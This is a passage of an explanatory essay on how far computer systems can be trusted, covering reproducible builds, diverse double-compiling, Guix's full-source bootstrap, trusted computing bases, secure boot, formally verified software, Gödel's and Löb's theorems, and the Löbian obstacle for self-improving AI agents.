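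Debian's service has this limitation by design. It uses Debian's record of each package's original build environment to recreate that environment, including the tools. Using the same tools helps produce the high rates, but it also copies any flaw those tools contain. Rebuilding does catch a compiler altered on only one machine, which is probably the more common kind of attack. But if the altered tool is part of the seed that everybody downloads, as in the NixOS experiment with `strip`, every package in a distribution could be both reproducible and corrupt.

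Diverse double-compiling can detect this because *T* replaces the suspect on one side of the comparison, but it works only for the tools that the tester replaces. In the GCC demonstration, Wheeler treated the assembler, the linker (which joins compiled pieces into one program) and the operating system as outside the test, and ran all the compilations on one Fedora machine. A flaw in one of those tools could have affected both sides equally and gone unnoticed. His remedy is to count every tool in doubt as part of "the compiler" and to build the other side in a different environment. To catch a corrupted `strip`, for example, a tester would have to include `strip` in the suspect and use an unrelated program for the same job in the first step.

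### A seed of 357 bytes

A full-source bootstrap never runs the tampered tool. Like other Linux distributions, GNU Guix used to start its builds from ready-made binaries that included GCC, a shell and the basic command-line utilities. These took up about 250 MB, and *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of the Guix manual, calls auditing them "next to impossible." In 2023 the developers announced that more than 22,000 packages were now built up from a 357-byte program.

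That program, hex0, reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, ignores the comments, and writes out the byte that each pair of digits stands for. One line of its source, for example, contains the digits 58, which encode a machine instruction, and a comment explaining that instruction. The source is therefore the binary written out as text with comments, and a patient person could check every byte against the processor's manual. For this reason, Guix counts the binary as source code.

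The chain then climbs through tools that are each a little easier to program:

1. hex0 builds hex1, and a few more small tools lead to M0, a simple assembler.
2. These lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
3. M2-Planet compiles Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme, written in about 5,000 lines of C.
4. Mes runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme, which compiles a modified TinyCC, the compiler that Wheeler knew as tcc.
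5. TinyCC leads to GCC 2.95.3, an old release, and that leads to GCC 4.9.4, which the rest of the system grows from.

The old releases are needed because newer ones require more software to build. Since 2013, as the Guix announcement explains, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a much larger language than C, and since 2018 building GNU's standard C library has required Python. Each change was convenient for the developers who made it, because they already had the required software. GCC first supported RISC-V processors in a version that needs a C++ compiler to build, so volunteers had to add that support to an older version.

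Besides the 357-byte seed, the build needs a ready-made copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to drive its early steps. This copy takes up about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times as much as the seed, and GNU's manual for Mes lists it among the binaries that the build still relies on. With Guile included, the unreadable part of the starting material has shrunk about tenfold in size rather than 700,000-fold. A corrupted copy of Guile could in principle interfere with any of the steps it runs, and comparing users' results would not expose it, because every Guix user starts with the same copy.

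The build also runs on an existing operating system kernel, the machine's firmware, and the processor. Firmware is software, so double-compiling could cover it if the manufacturer released the source. Wheeler thinks the method could extend to chips, but a tester would need a way to tell whether two chips are identical, and manufacturers often keep the actual layouts secret even from the chips' designers.

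The full chain works on 32-bit and 64-bit PC processors. According to Guix's manual, work on ARM processors and on the Hurd, GNU's own kernel, is ongoing. Laurent Huberdeau presented a different approach in early 2026, Reproducible Builds reported: pnut, a C compiler that can build itself and TinyCC from readable source using any standard Unix shell. A shell is far larger than hex0 and impractical to read byte by byte, but several unrelated shells exist, so a user can repeat the build with another one and compare the results, much as a tester changes *T*.

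### Using a bootstrap as the second compiler

A bootstrap by itself gives users a new compiler with a more trustworthy origin, but it doesn't show whether the old one was corrupt. Users who rely on it alone must also trust the new starting point. For this reason, Wheeler argues against simply adopting *T* for everyday use, since an attacker who later altered *T* would regain control of every compiler built with it.

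The two methods work well together, because a compiler built from readable text makes a very good *T*. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer combined them for OCaml in a project called Camlboot. OCaml's compiler is self-hosting, and its developers distribute a bootstrap binary with the source. Courant and his colleagues wrote a compiler in Scheme for a small part of OCaml, then used that part to write an interpreter that can run the real compiler's source. They applied diverse double-compiling to the bootstrap binary of OCaml 4.07 and found no trusting-trust attack. OCaml's users already depended on this binary, unlike the GCC that Wheeler built for his test.

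## How small can the trusted part of a computer system be?

Even the Guix bootstrap runs on an operating system, firmware and a processor that its users have to trust. Engineers have been trying to shrink that layer since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

According to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the Air Force's problem was that existing systems could keep outsiders away but could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. "Tiger teams" that tried to break into such systems had succeeded every time. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

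The proposed solution was a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It checks every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, failed all three. Testers had repeatedly broken into it. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with this check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, so even if it counted as the monitor itself, it was far too large to analyze completely.

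The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, popularized a broader term, the *trusted computing base* (TCB), for all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. Designers have to build the system so that nothing outside the TCB needs to be trusted. Any part that must be trusted is therefore in the TCB, even if nobody has listed it.

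The Orange Book graded systems from D up to A. From class B3 upward, developers had to put significant engineering work into simplifying the trusted computing base (TCB) and removing anything not needed for protection. The Department of Defense reasoned that more code makes it harder to be confident the TCB works in all circumstances. When developers add security to a finished system, the TCB tends to spread over most of it. Evaluators then had to rely on tests, which can't cover every case, so these systems received lower grades.

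People must trust everything a system's security depends on, even what a diagram leaves outside the trusted boundary. Anderson's design assumed working hardware, correct identification of users and physical protection of the machine. Developers would also have to certify that their compilers contained no trap doors, or check the compilers' output independently. It took engineers more than thirty years to do both.

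### Starting a computer from a small root

A trusted computing base (TCB) offers little protection if an attacker can replace it before it starts. When a computer starts, a small program loads a larger one, which eventually loads the operating system. Whoever controls an early program can control everything loaded after it.

A *chain of trust* begins with code that nobody can change after manufacture, often because it is part of the chip. Each stage then examines the next, in one of two common ways, before handing over control.

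In *verified boot*, each stage contains a public key, and the next stage comes with a digital signature that only the holder of the matching private key could have made. If the signature is not valid for that stage's code, the computer does not run that stage.

In *measured boot*, each stage calculates a *hash* of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. It records the hash in a protected register, usually in a separate security chip, and then runs the code whatever the result. Software cannot set this register directly. It can only extend it, using a hash function *H*:

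*new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)*

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading without restarting the machine. Another computer can request a signed copy of the final value and compare it with the value it expects.

Both methods can show that the machine loaded the expected code, but not that the code is good. For example, Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* concerns start-up programs that Microsoft had validly signed but later had to revoke because of a security flaw. The checks also happen only at loading, so they don't detect an attacker who takes over a program once it is running.

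Nothing earlier in the chain can check the first stage. Making it unchangeable protects it from tampering but also prevents anyone from repairing a mistake in it.

### When a root key leaks or a certificate expires

Most Windows PCs use a form of verified boot called Secure Boot. Its root is the *platform key*, which usually belongs to the manufacturer. As Windows Latest's *Windows 11's Secure Boot 2023 updates are failing across some PCs* (2026) explains, whoever controls this key controls the whole Secure Boot configuration. Holders of the *key exchange keys*, which sit below the platform key, can update the list of software the PC may run at start-up and the list of software it must block.

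In 2024, the security company Binarly disclosed a failure of the root, which it called PKfail. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of computer models with a test platform key from the firmware supplier AMI. They should have replaced the key, whose certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one such key had leaked online. An attacker with this key and enough access to a machine could approve malicious start-up code. Every later signature check would then succeed, because the checks worked as designed but relied on a key that nobody had checked.

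Even a sound root eventually needs maintenance. Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates dated from 2011, and Notebookcheck lists June 24, June 27 and October 19, 2026 as the expiry dates for three of them. Microsoft had to replace them on computers already in use worldwide. The manufacturers' platform keys stayed in place, so the change was just below the root. Each PC would accept a new certificate only if it was authorized by a key the PC already recognized.

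The replacement went smoothly for many PCs. Microsoft noted that many of those made since 2024 already had the new certificates, and most others were due to receive them automatically. The company began the updates in January with models it had "high confidence" could take them (Microsoft, 2026).

The difficulties mostly came from firmware. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes one writer's attempt to update 10 to 15 PCs. Some ASUS boards could not take the list of blocked software until the owner temporarily switched Secure Boot off, and almost every ASRock system needed its keys reset manually. In May, a Microsoft employee said that some machines could not accept the new key exchange key without new firmware. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reported in July that older devices might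 be unable to get the new certificate if their manufacturers no longer supplied updates.

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that these PCs still start and operate normally. But, according to Notebookcheck, they can no longer receive updates to the Secure Boot lists. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a signed start-up program next year, these machines will still accept that program. This was probably better than a strict cutoff, which would have left many people with computers that wouldn't start, but it means the PCs' protection weakens without any obvious symptom.

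### How a proof removes parts from the base

A chain of trust controls which code gets into the TCB, and a proof can show that the code is correct. The developers write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program should do. They then prove that the program meets it for every possible input, and a proof checker examines each step. If the program violates the specification, no valid proof exists, so users no longer need to trust that the programmers were careful.

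Users must instead trust that the specification describes what they want, that the mathematical model of the programming language or processor is accurate, and that the proof checker works. This is an improvement if those things are simpler than the program, or if many other people rely on them and have tested them.

The best-known example is seL4, a small *kernel*, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It consisted of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) puts the effort at around 20 person-years. By 2014 the specifications and proofs came to 480,000 lines, roughly fifty for every line of C, but they also covered more properties than the original proof.

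Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Because their proof covered the source code and not the binary that computers run, a malicious compiler could still carry out a trusting-trust attack.

In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler. They compiled seL4 with ordinary GCC, converted the resulting machine code into logical formulas, and proved almost automatically that each function in the binary does what its source does. If GCC had made a harmful change to one of these functions, the proof would have failed. The procedure only had to work on this one program, and any function it could not handle would have been left unproved. The proof still did not cover the assembly routines.

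This was Anderson's option of checking the compiler's output. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy presented in 2006, is an example of the other option, certifying the compiler. Its proof establishes that every valid program compiled with it behaves as the source specifies, whereas the seL4 team has to repeat its check for each new binary. Ringer and colleagues report that CompCert's original development had about 35,000 lines, of which only 13 percent were the compiler itself and the rest were specifications and proofs.

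Tests suggest that verification made CompCert more reliable. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used set of compilers. It found none in the verified parts of CompCert, but it did find some in the then-unverified front end, the part that first processes the source code.

CompCert's developers write it in the language of the Coq proof assistant. To run it, they translate it into OCaml and compile the result with the OCaml compiler, which the proof doesn't cover. Courant and colleagues tested the bootstrap binary of this self-hosting compiler, so their result indirectly supports CompCert too. CakeML, another verified compiler, avoids this gap by compiling itself.

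### Small code can still be wrong

Proof can also keep a large, complicated program out of the TCB. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel after they pass an automatic safety verifier. The verifier sometimes rejects safe programs because its analysis is imprecise. A research system called BCF lets a powerful solver outside the kernel supply a proof of safety. The kernel has to trust the roughly 5,000-line checker that examines the proof, but not the solver.

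This checker had serious errors, even though its 5,000 lines were few enough for a patient expert to read. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) report finding 13 bugs in it while trying to describe it formally. Some steps accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. The researchers showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved it correct. It ran 1.3 times faster than the original and, in their tests, accepted every valid proof that the original accepted.

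Cai and colleagues also list what users of Keel still have to trust. The list leaves out Lean, the proof assistant they used, and the hardware, which belong on it as well. The four proofs compare as follows:

| Proof | Specification still trusted | Models still trusted | Tools and other parts still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 source, 2009 | What the kernel should do | The C language | Proof checker, compiler, assembly and start-up code, hardware |
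| seL4 binary, 2013 | What the kernel should do | The processor's instructions | Proof checkers, automatic solvers, assembly and start-up code, hardware |
| CompCert | That compiled programs behave like their source | C and assembly language | Coq, the translation to OCaml, OCaml's compiler, assembler, linker, hardware |
| Keel | That it accepts only genuine proofs, and uses memory safely | Computer arithmetic, a subset of C, Linux's internal functions | Lean, the eBPF verifier, the program that writes out the C code, the C compiler, hardware |

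### A compression library that was proved correct

A 2026 test of lean-zip, a library for compressing and decompressing files, showed why these lists matter. Ten AI agents had written the library and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. This would also be true of a program that returned its input unchanged, so a useful specification has to contain more. lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the compression format.

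kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, look for errors. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude mainly used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them cause a failure. In about 19 hours it ran the library more than 105 million times.

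It found no memory errors in the library's own code, which is an excellent result for software of this kind. But it found two bugs that the proofs had not ruled out.

One bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. The proofs had assumed that this code was correct. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. If *n* was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum exceeded that limit and wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block of memory and let the program write far more data into it than it could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 to that point, and a fix was pending when the author wrote.

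The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which none of the theorems covered. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The library tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, and crashed.

The two bugs need different remedies. The runtime was trusted but had a bug, so its developers can fix it and perhaps prove it correct. For the archive reader, someone first had to notice that a specification was missing, which rechecking the existing proofs would never have revealed. Fuzzing found both bugs because it ran the complete program, including everything the proofs assumed. It usefully complements proof for much the same reason that an unrelated compiler is useful in diverse double-compiling.

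### Cheaper proofs

For decades, developers verified little software, mainly because verification cost too much. Verifying seL4 took years of expert labor, which few developers would have spent on a compression library. This is changing quickly. According to kirancodes.me, AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip and its proofs autonomously.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes the economics of a five-week project in which Hickey used consumer AI subscriptions to direct a group of AI agents. The agents produced a small compiler, an operating program and a processor design, which went to a chip manufacturing service. No human reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that other people would get the same result.

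The AI agents that write a proof don't have to be in the TCB, because the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. Hickey's records list 255 design errors that the checker and the other agents caught in two weeks, and no incorrect proof was accepted. But only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements in the first submitted chip design came from designs checked in Lean. Agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language, and other tools checked parts of that work.

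An AI-written specification is riskier than an AI-written proof because the checker can't verify that a theorem is the one people wanted. Hickey therefore reserved human attention for the theorem statements. The agents also had to restate each specification in simpler terms and prove that the original implied the simpler version. The simpler version may leave something out, but everything it states has been proved.

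## Can a reasoner prove itself, or its successor, sound?

A proof about a program is only as reliable as the theory it uses. A *theory* is a set of axioms and rules for deducing statements from them. Two standard examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, a theory of sets that can express nearly all ordinary mathematics. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including false ones about software, so people who rely on PA or ZFC would like a proof that their theory is consistent or, better, sound.

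In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Therefore, in the simplest chain of reasoners, where all use the same consistent theory, none can prove that the next one reasons soundly.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel coded strings of symbols as numbers. A proof is a string of symbols, so "*A* has a proof in theory *T*" becomes a statement about numbers, which *T* can express. Logicians write this statement as □*A*. The statement that *T* is consistent is then "not □(0 = 1)".

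Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory *T* that is consistent, includes a modest amount of arithmetic (PA has more than enough) and has axioms that a computer program can list. Such a theory does not prove its own consistency. The theorem also requires □ to describe provability in the normal way, which comes down to three conditions:

1. If *T* proves *A*, then *T* proves □*A*.
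2. *T* proves that if □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, then □*B*.
3. *T* proves that if □*A*, then □□*A*.

Condition 1 holds because *T* can confirm any particular proof by calculation. Condition 2 means that *T* can join proofs, and condition 3 means that *T* can prove condition 1 about itself.

A theory *T* that proved its own soundness would prove □*A* → *A* for every sentence *A*, meaning that if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true. When *A* is 0 = 1, this becomes "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1." Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to saying that *T* does not prove 0 = 1, that is, that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent *T* cannot prove its own consistency.

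The difficulty extends beyond strange cases like 0 = 1 to more useful sentences. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that, under the same three conditions, *T* proves □*A* → *A* only if *T* already proves *A*. For example, PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it already proves 2 + 2 = 4.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself, much as Thompson's self-printing programs do. *T* proves that *S* is equivalent to □*S* → *A*, or "if this sentence has a proof, then *A*." Suppose that *T* also proves □*A* → *A*. Then:

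1. *T* proves that if □*S*, then □(□*S* → *A*), by conditions 1 and 2.
2. *T* proves that if □*S*, then □□*S*, by condition 3.
3. Combining these, *T* proves that if □*S*, then □*A*, by condition 2.
4. *T* therefore proves that if □*S*, then *A*, because it proves □*A* → *A*.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*.
6. *T* then proves □*S*, by condition 1, and so proves *A*, by line 4.

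### Why a self-proof would be weak evidence

Even without Gödel's theorem, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. GCC's comparison of successive builds has a similar weakness, since a corrupted compiler can also pass it. If a theory meets Gödel's conditions, a proof of its own consistency would show that it is inconsistent, because no consistent theory that meets them can prove its own consistency.

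A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. The enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency, because it contains PA. If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, because PA cannot refute the new axiom, but it is unsound, because the axiom is false. A theory's theorems about its own reliability can therefore be wrong in either direction.

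Consistency is still enough for some important purposes. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) considers proofs that a program never does some forbidden thing. If a theory proved this and it was false, some input would make the program do the forbidden thing after a finite number of steps. The theory could confirm that run by calculation, so it would prove both the safety claim and its negation, and would be inconsistent. Anyone who accepts the theory's consistency can therefore believe its safety proofs without assuming that everything it proves is true.

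A stronger theory can prove the consistency of a weaker one, but the stronger theory's own consistency then needs support. Kang and Kim argue that relying on a theory is still worthwhile because it replaces a new assumption about the safety of each program with a single assumption shared by all the proofs, that a standard theory is consistent. Logicians have studied the consistency of such theories for a century.

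### Adding trust one theory at a time

Mathematicians who use PA usually believe that it is consistent, even though PA doesn't prove this. They can add this belief to PA as a new axiom. The resulting stronger theory proves PA's consistency but not its own, so they can repeat the step.

A stronger step adds the statement □*A* → *A* for every sentence *A*, where □ refers to provability in the *old* theory. Logicians call this a *reflection principle*. Adopting it means trusting everything the old theory proves. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the added statements apply only to proofs in the old theory.

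If the old theory is sound, the new one is too, so every theory in the chain is sound if the first one is. But the old theory does not justify the step to the new one. A person decides to trust the old theory and adds that trust as an axiom. Each theory can prove more than the last because it assumes more.

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing asked what happens when the process continues past all the finite stages. One can combine the axioms of the theories at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on into a single theory, add a statement that the combined theory is consistent, and keep going. The *ordinals* are numbers for counting such stages. The combined theory is stage ω, and the theory with the added statement is stage ω + 1.

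Turing proved that whenever every whole number passes a test that a program can carry out, some theory at stage ω + 1 proves that they all pass.

The result depends on how one describes the stages. Combining infinitely many theories requires a program that lists them, and such a program is the core of an *ordinal notation*. Many different programs describe the same stage, and Turing chose an unusual one. The combined theory is *U*, and the next theory, *U⁺*, adds the axiom that *U* is consistent. Before listing each ordinary theory, the program tests a new whole number. If a number fails the test, the program lists *U⁺* instead.

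If some number failed the test, *U* would contain an axiom asserting its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem *U* would be inconsistent. *U⁺* can prove this implication. Because *U⁺* also has the axiom that *U* is consistent, it proves that no number fails the test.

This proof is valid, but nobody can learn anything from it. A person should accept *U⁺* only if the program lists the ordinary theories, and it does so only if no number ever fails the test. The choice of notation therefore already assumes that the sentence is true, and the person would have to know this before having any reason to trust the theory that proves it.

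Solomon Feferman (1962) extended the construction in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*. With a stronger reflection principle and suitable notations, the progression eventually proves every true sentence of arithmetic. However, no program can pick out the right notations, because such a program could be used to list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's work shows is impossible.

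### Theories that prove their own consistency

Some theories avoid Gödel's theorem by failing to meet its conditions. From the 1990s onward, Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Instead of addition and multiplication, their basic operations are subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than their inputs. These theories can describe multiplication but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, so they cannot carry out the reasoning about long proofs that Gödel's argument requires.

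Willard could then add an axiom stating, in effect, that no contradiction follows from these axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, but Willard proved that these weaker theories remain consistent. Some of them are also useful, because they can prove translated versions of every theorem of PA stating that all numbers pass some simple test.

Willard's theories prove their own consistency, but only because it is one of their axioms. The reason to believe that axiom is Willard's proof that the theories are consistent, which uses a stronger theory. Someone who doubted one of the weaker theories would get no reason to trust it from its proof of its own consistency.

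*The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) argues that PA can prove its own consistency if consistency is stated in another form. Gödel's version is a single sentence about all numbers. PA's axioms allow interpretations with extra, infinitely large "numbers" that don't encode any proof anyone could write, so Artemov regards the single sentence as stronger than necessary. He instead treats consistency as an infinite list of statements, one for each possible proof *D*, that *D* does not end in 0 = 1.

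His argument gives a procedure for proving any statement on this list in PA. Each *D* is finite, so its formulas have a maximum complexity. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. The procedure uses the definition for *D*'s level to show that every line of *D* is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, *D* does not end in it. PA also proves that the procedure always works.

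One reply is that such a procedure is too easy to find. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simple argument for this, which already appears in Feferman's paper. If a given *D* does not end in a contradiction, the theory can confirm this by checking *D*. If it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves every statement, including the statement that *D* does not end in a contradiction. So any theory containing PA proves that it can prove every item on Artemov's list, even if the theory is inconsistent. The existence of a procedure is therefore no evidence that the theory is consistent. Artemov's procedure is more informative, because it explains why proofs in PA don't lead to contradictions.

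The other reply is that the last step relies on the reflection principle again. PA proves that it can prove each item on the list, but concluding that the items are all true requires trust in PA. Weaver shows that in any consistent theory containing PA, some instances of this step are unprovable. Artemov's argument may be illuminating to mathematicians who already trust PA, but it gives those who doubt PA little reason to start trusting it.

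### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

These limits became a practical problem for researchers studying how an AI system could safely improve itself. Before an *agent* (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) builds a more capable successor or rewrites its own program, it needs reason to believe that the new system will act well.

An agent cannot show that a smarter successor is sound by predicting each of its actions. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied such problems, explains that an agent able to predict those actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The report calls this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a successor in more abstract terms.

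People already trust reasoners whose individual decisions they can't predict. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they had studied how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and would do so effectively.

A self-improving agent has to reason about itself, whereas Deep Blue's programmers were separate from the program they designed. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this as one of several problems for agents that are part of their own environment. Most older theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

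### A chain that counts down

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Each agent acts only when it can prove that the action meets its goal.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a clear version of this design. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests a better action and supplies a proof that it does at least as well as the default. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. The Linux kernel similarly uses an untrusted solver with a small proof checker.

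A person can easily see why this is safe. The agent either takes the default action or has a proof that its action is at least as good, and if the agent's theory is sound, what it proves is true. But the agent cannot use the same reasoning to approve a successor with the same design, because the reasoning assumes that the theory is sound, and the agent cannot prove that about its own theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

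One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Suppose an agent controls the valves of a dam, and it may open a valve only after proving that this will not cause a flood. Building another agent is also an action, so the agent needs a proof for that too. Let *T₀* be PA, let *T₁* be PA plus a reflection principle for PA, and let *T₂* be *T₁* plus a reflection principle for *T₁*. Agent 2, which uses *T₂*, can approve Agent 1 as follows:

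1. Agent 1's program allows it to act only if *T₁* proves that the action will not cause a flood. Agent 2 can prove this by examining the program.
2. Whatever *T₁* proves is true. This is an axiom of *T₂*.
3. So nothing that Agent 1 does will cause a flood.

Agent 2 approves Agent 1 without predicting which valves it will open, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle. Agent 1 can approve Agent 0 in the same way, but Agent 0 cannot approve a successor.

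| Agent | Its theory | Which successor can it approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | *T₂*, which trusts *T₁* | Agent 1 |
| Agent 1 | *T₁*, which trusts PA | Agent 0 |
| Agent 0 | PA | None that also uses PA |

Agent 0 can still open valves, but it cannot build even an exact copy of itself, because it would have to prove in PA that whatever PA proves about floods is true. Fallenstein and Soares start their chain from ZFC instead of PA and note that an agent with theory *T₇* can rewrite itself only seven times.

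This may be less limiting than it sounds, because only the list of axioms shrinks, and every theory in the chain still includes all of PA or ZFC. Later agents could have faster hardware and much better methods of finding proofs. The builders could also start with *T* at a million. But the number of rewrites always has a limit, and the builders have to accept the strongest theory at the start. For the chain that starts from ZFC, they can justify the consistency of every theory in it by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. A review published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes software that can reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, and so on. How deep this nesting can go also depends on how large a set the user is willing to assume.

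The obstacle also applies to the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine cannot verify a successor that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any change is better than staying as it is. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could accept a "proof" of anything, and by luck it might accept the best possible plan. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite would do strictly better.

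### The procrastination paradox

If agents trust successors that use the same theory, as people seem to trust their future selves, the theory becomes inconsistent and the agents can make obviously bad decisions.

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. Each minute, it can press the button or wait. The agent reasons: "Suppose I don't press it now. Next minute I will either press it or have a proof that I'll press it later. Either way, I will press it eventually, so I don't need to press it now." It reasons the same way every minute and never presses the button.

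Each decision depends only on trust in the next one, so no particular version of the agent ever has to do what the agent promised.

An agent that uses ZFC avoids this because it cannot prove that its later self will reason soundly. It therefore cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares say that the Löbian obstacle solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC. Any proposal that removes the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back. They report that versions of the paradox exposed problems in two earlier proposals, including one by Paul Christiano and others that replaced proofs with probabilities.

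### Endless chains with limited trust

Gödel's theorem allows an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found one. An agent could use it to approve an unlimited number of successors without the theories becoming steadily weaker. But Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* points out that the theories in this sequence are consistent but unsound, so an agent that used one of them could reason correctly from its axioms to a false conclusion.

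Fallenstein and Christiano found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one sound, but only for certain statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe these as statements that something holds at every step, where a computer can check any single step. One example is "For every time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*", provided that a computer could in principle simulate the environment.

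This restriction resolves the button problem. "The agent will eventually press the button" is not a statement of the permitted kind, because no finite wait can prove it false, so an agent cannot rely on its successor's proof of it. If the agent instead values a reward less the later it arrives, so that the total possible reward is finite, Fallenstein and Soares can express comparisons between plans as statements of the permitted kind. The agent can then approve an endless series of rewrites of itself and still has a reason not to delay.

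This is probably the best result for agents that rely entirely on proofs. The method can handle requirements that something bad never happens, and many safety requirements take this form. Its main limitation is that it cannot pass on an open-ended promise to do something good eventually.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver begins with a simpler case, in which a machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory and reports whenever it has proved a sentence that would permit some action. Even if the machine knows that the assistant reasons perfectly, it cannot act on the report, because it cannot deduce that the sentence is true from the fact that it has a proof. The machine has to get the full proof and check every line.

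The builders could program the machine to accept "*A* has a proof" as permission to act whenever it would accept *A* itself. This helps with the assistant, but it doesn't cover every case where the machine ought to be able to act. For example, the machine might prove "either *A* is true or *A* has a proof" without being able to prove either half.

Weaver's solution adds the concept of assertibility to the theory. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The theory includes the principle that if *A*, then *A* is assertible, but it omits the reverse, that if *A* is assertible, then *A*. It also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

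The reverse principle has to be dropped because it leads to a contradiction for sentences such as "this sentence is not assertible." If the sentence held, it would be assertible by the first principle, but it states that it is not, so it cannot hold. The reverse principle would then imply that the sentence is not assertible. But that is what it states, so it would hold after all.

The resulting theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the theory proves only that its consistency is assertible, not that it is consistent. Weaver then lets the machine act on "*A* is assertible" whenever it could act on *A*. The machine can now use its assistant's reports, and the case with two halves also works.

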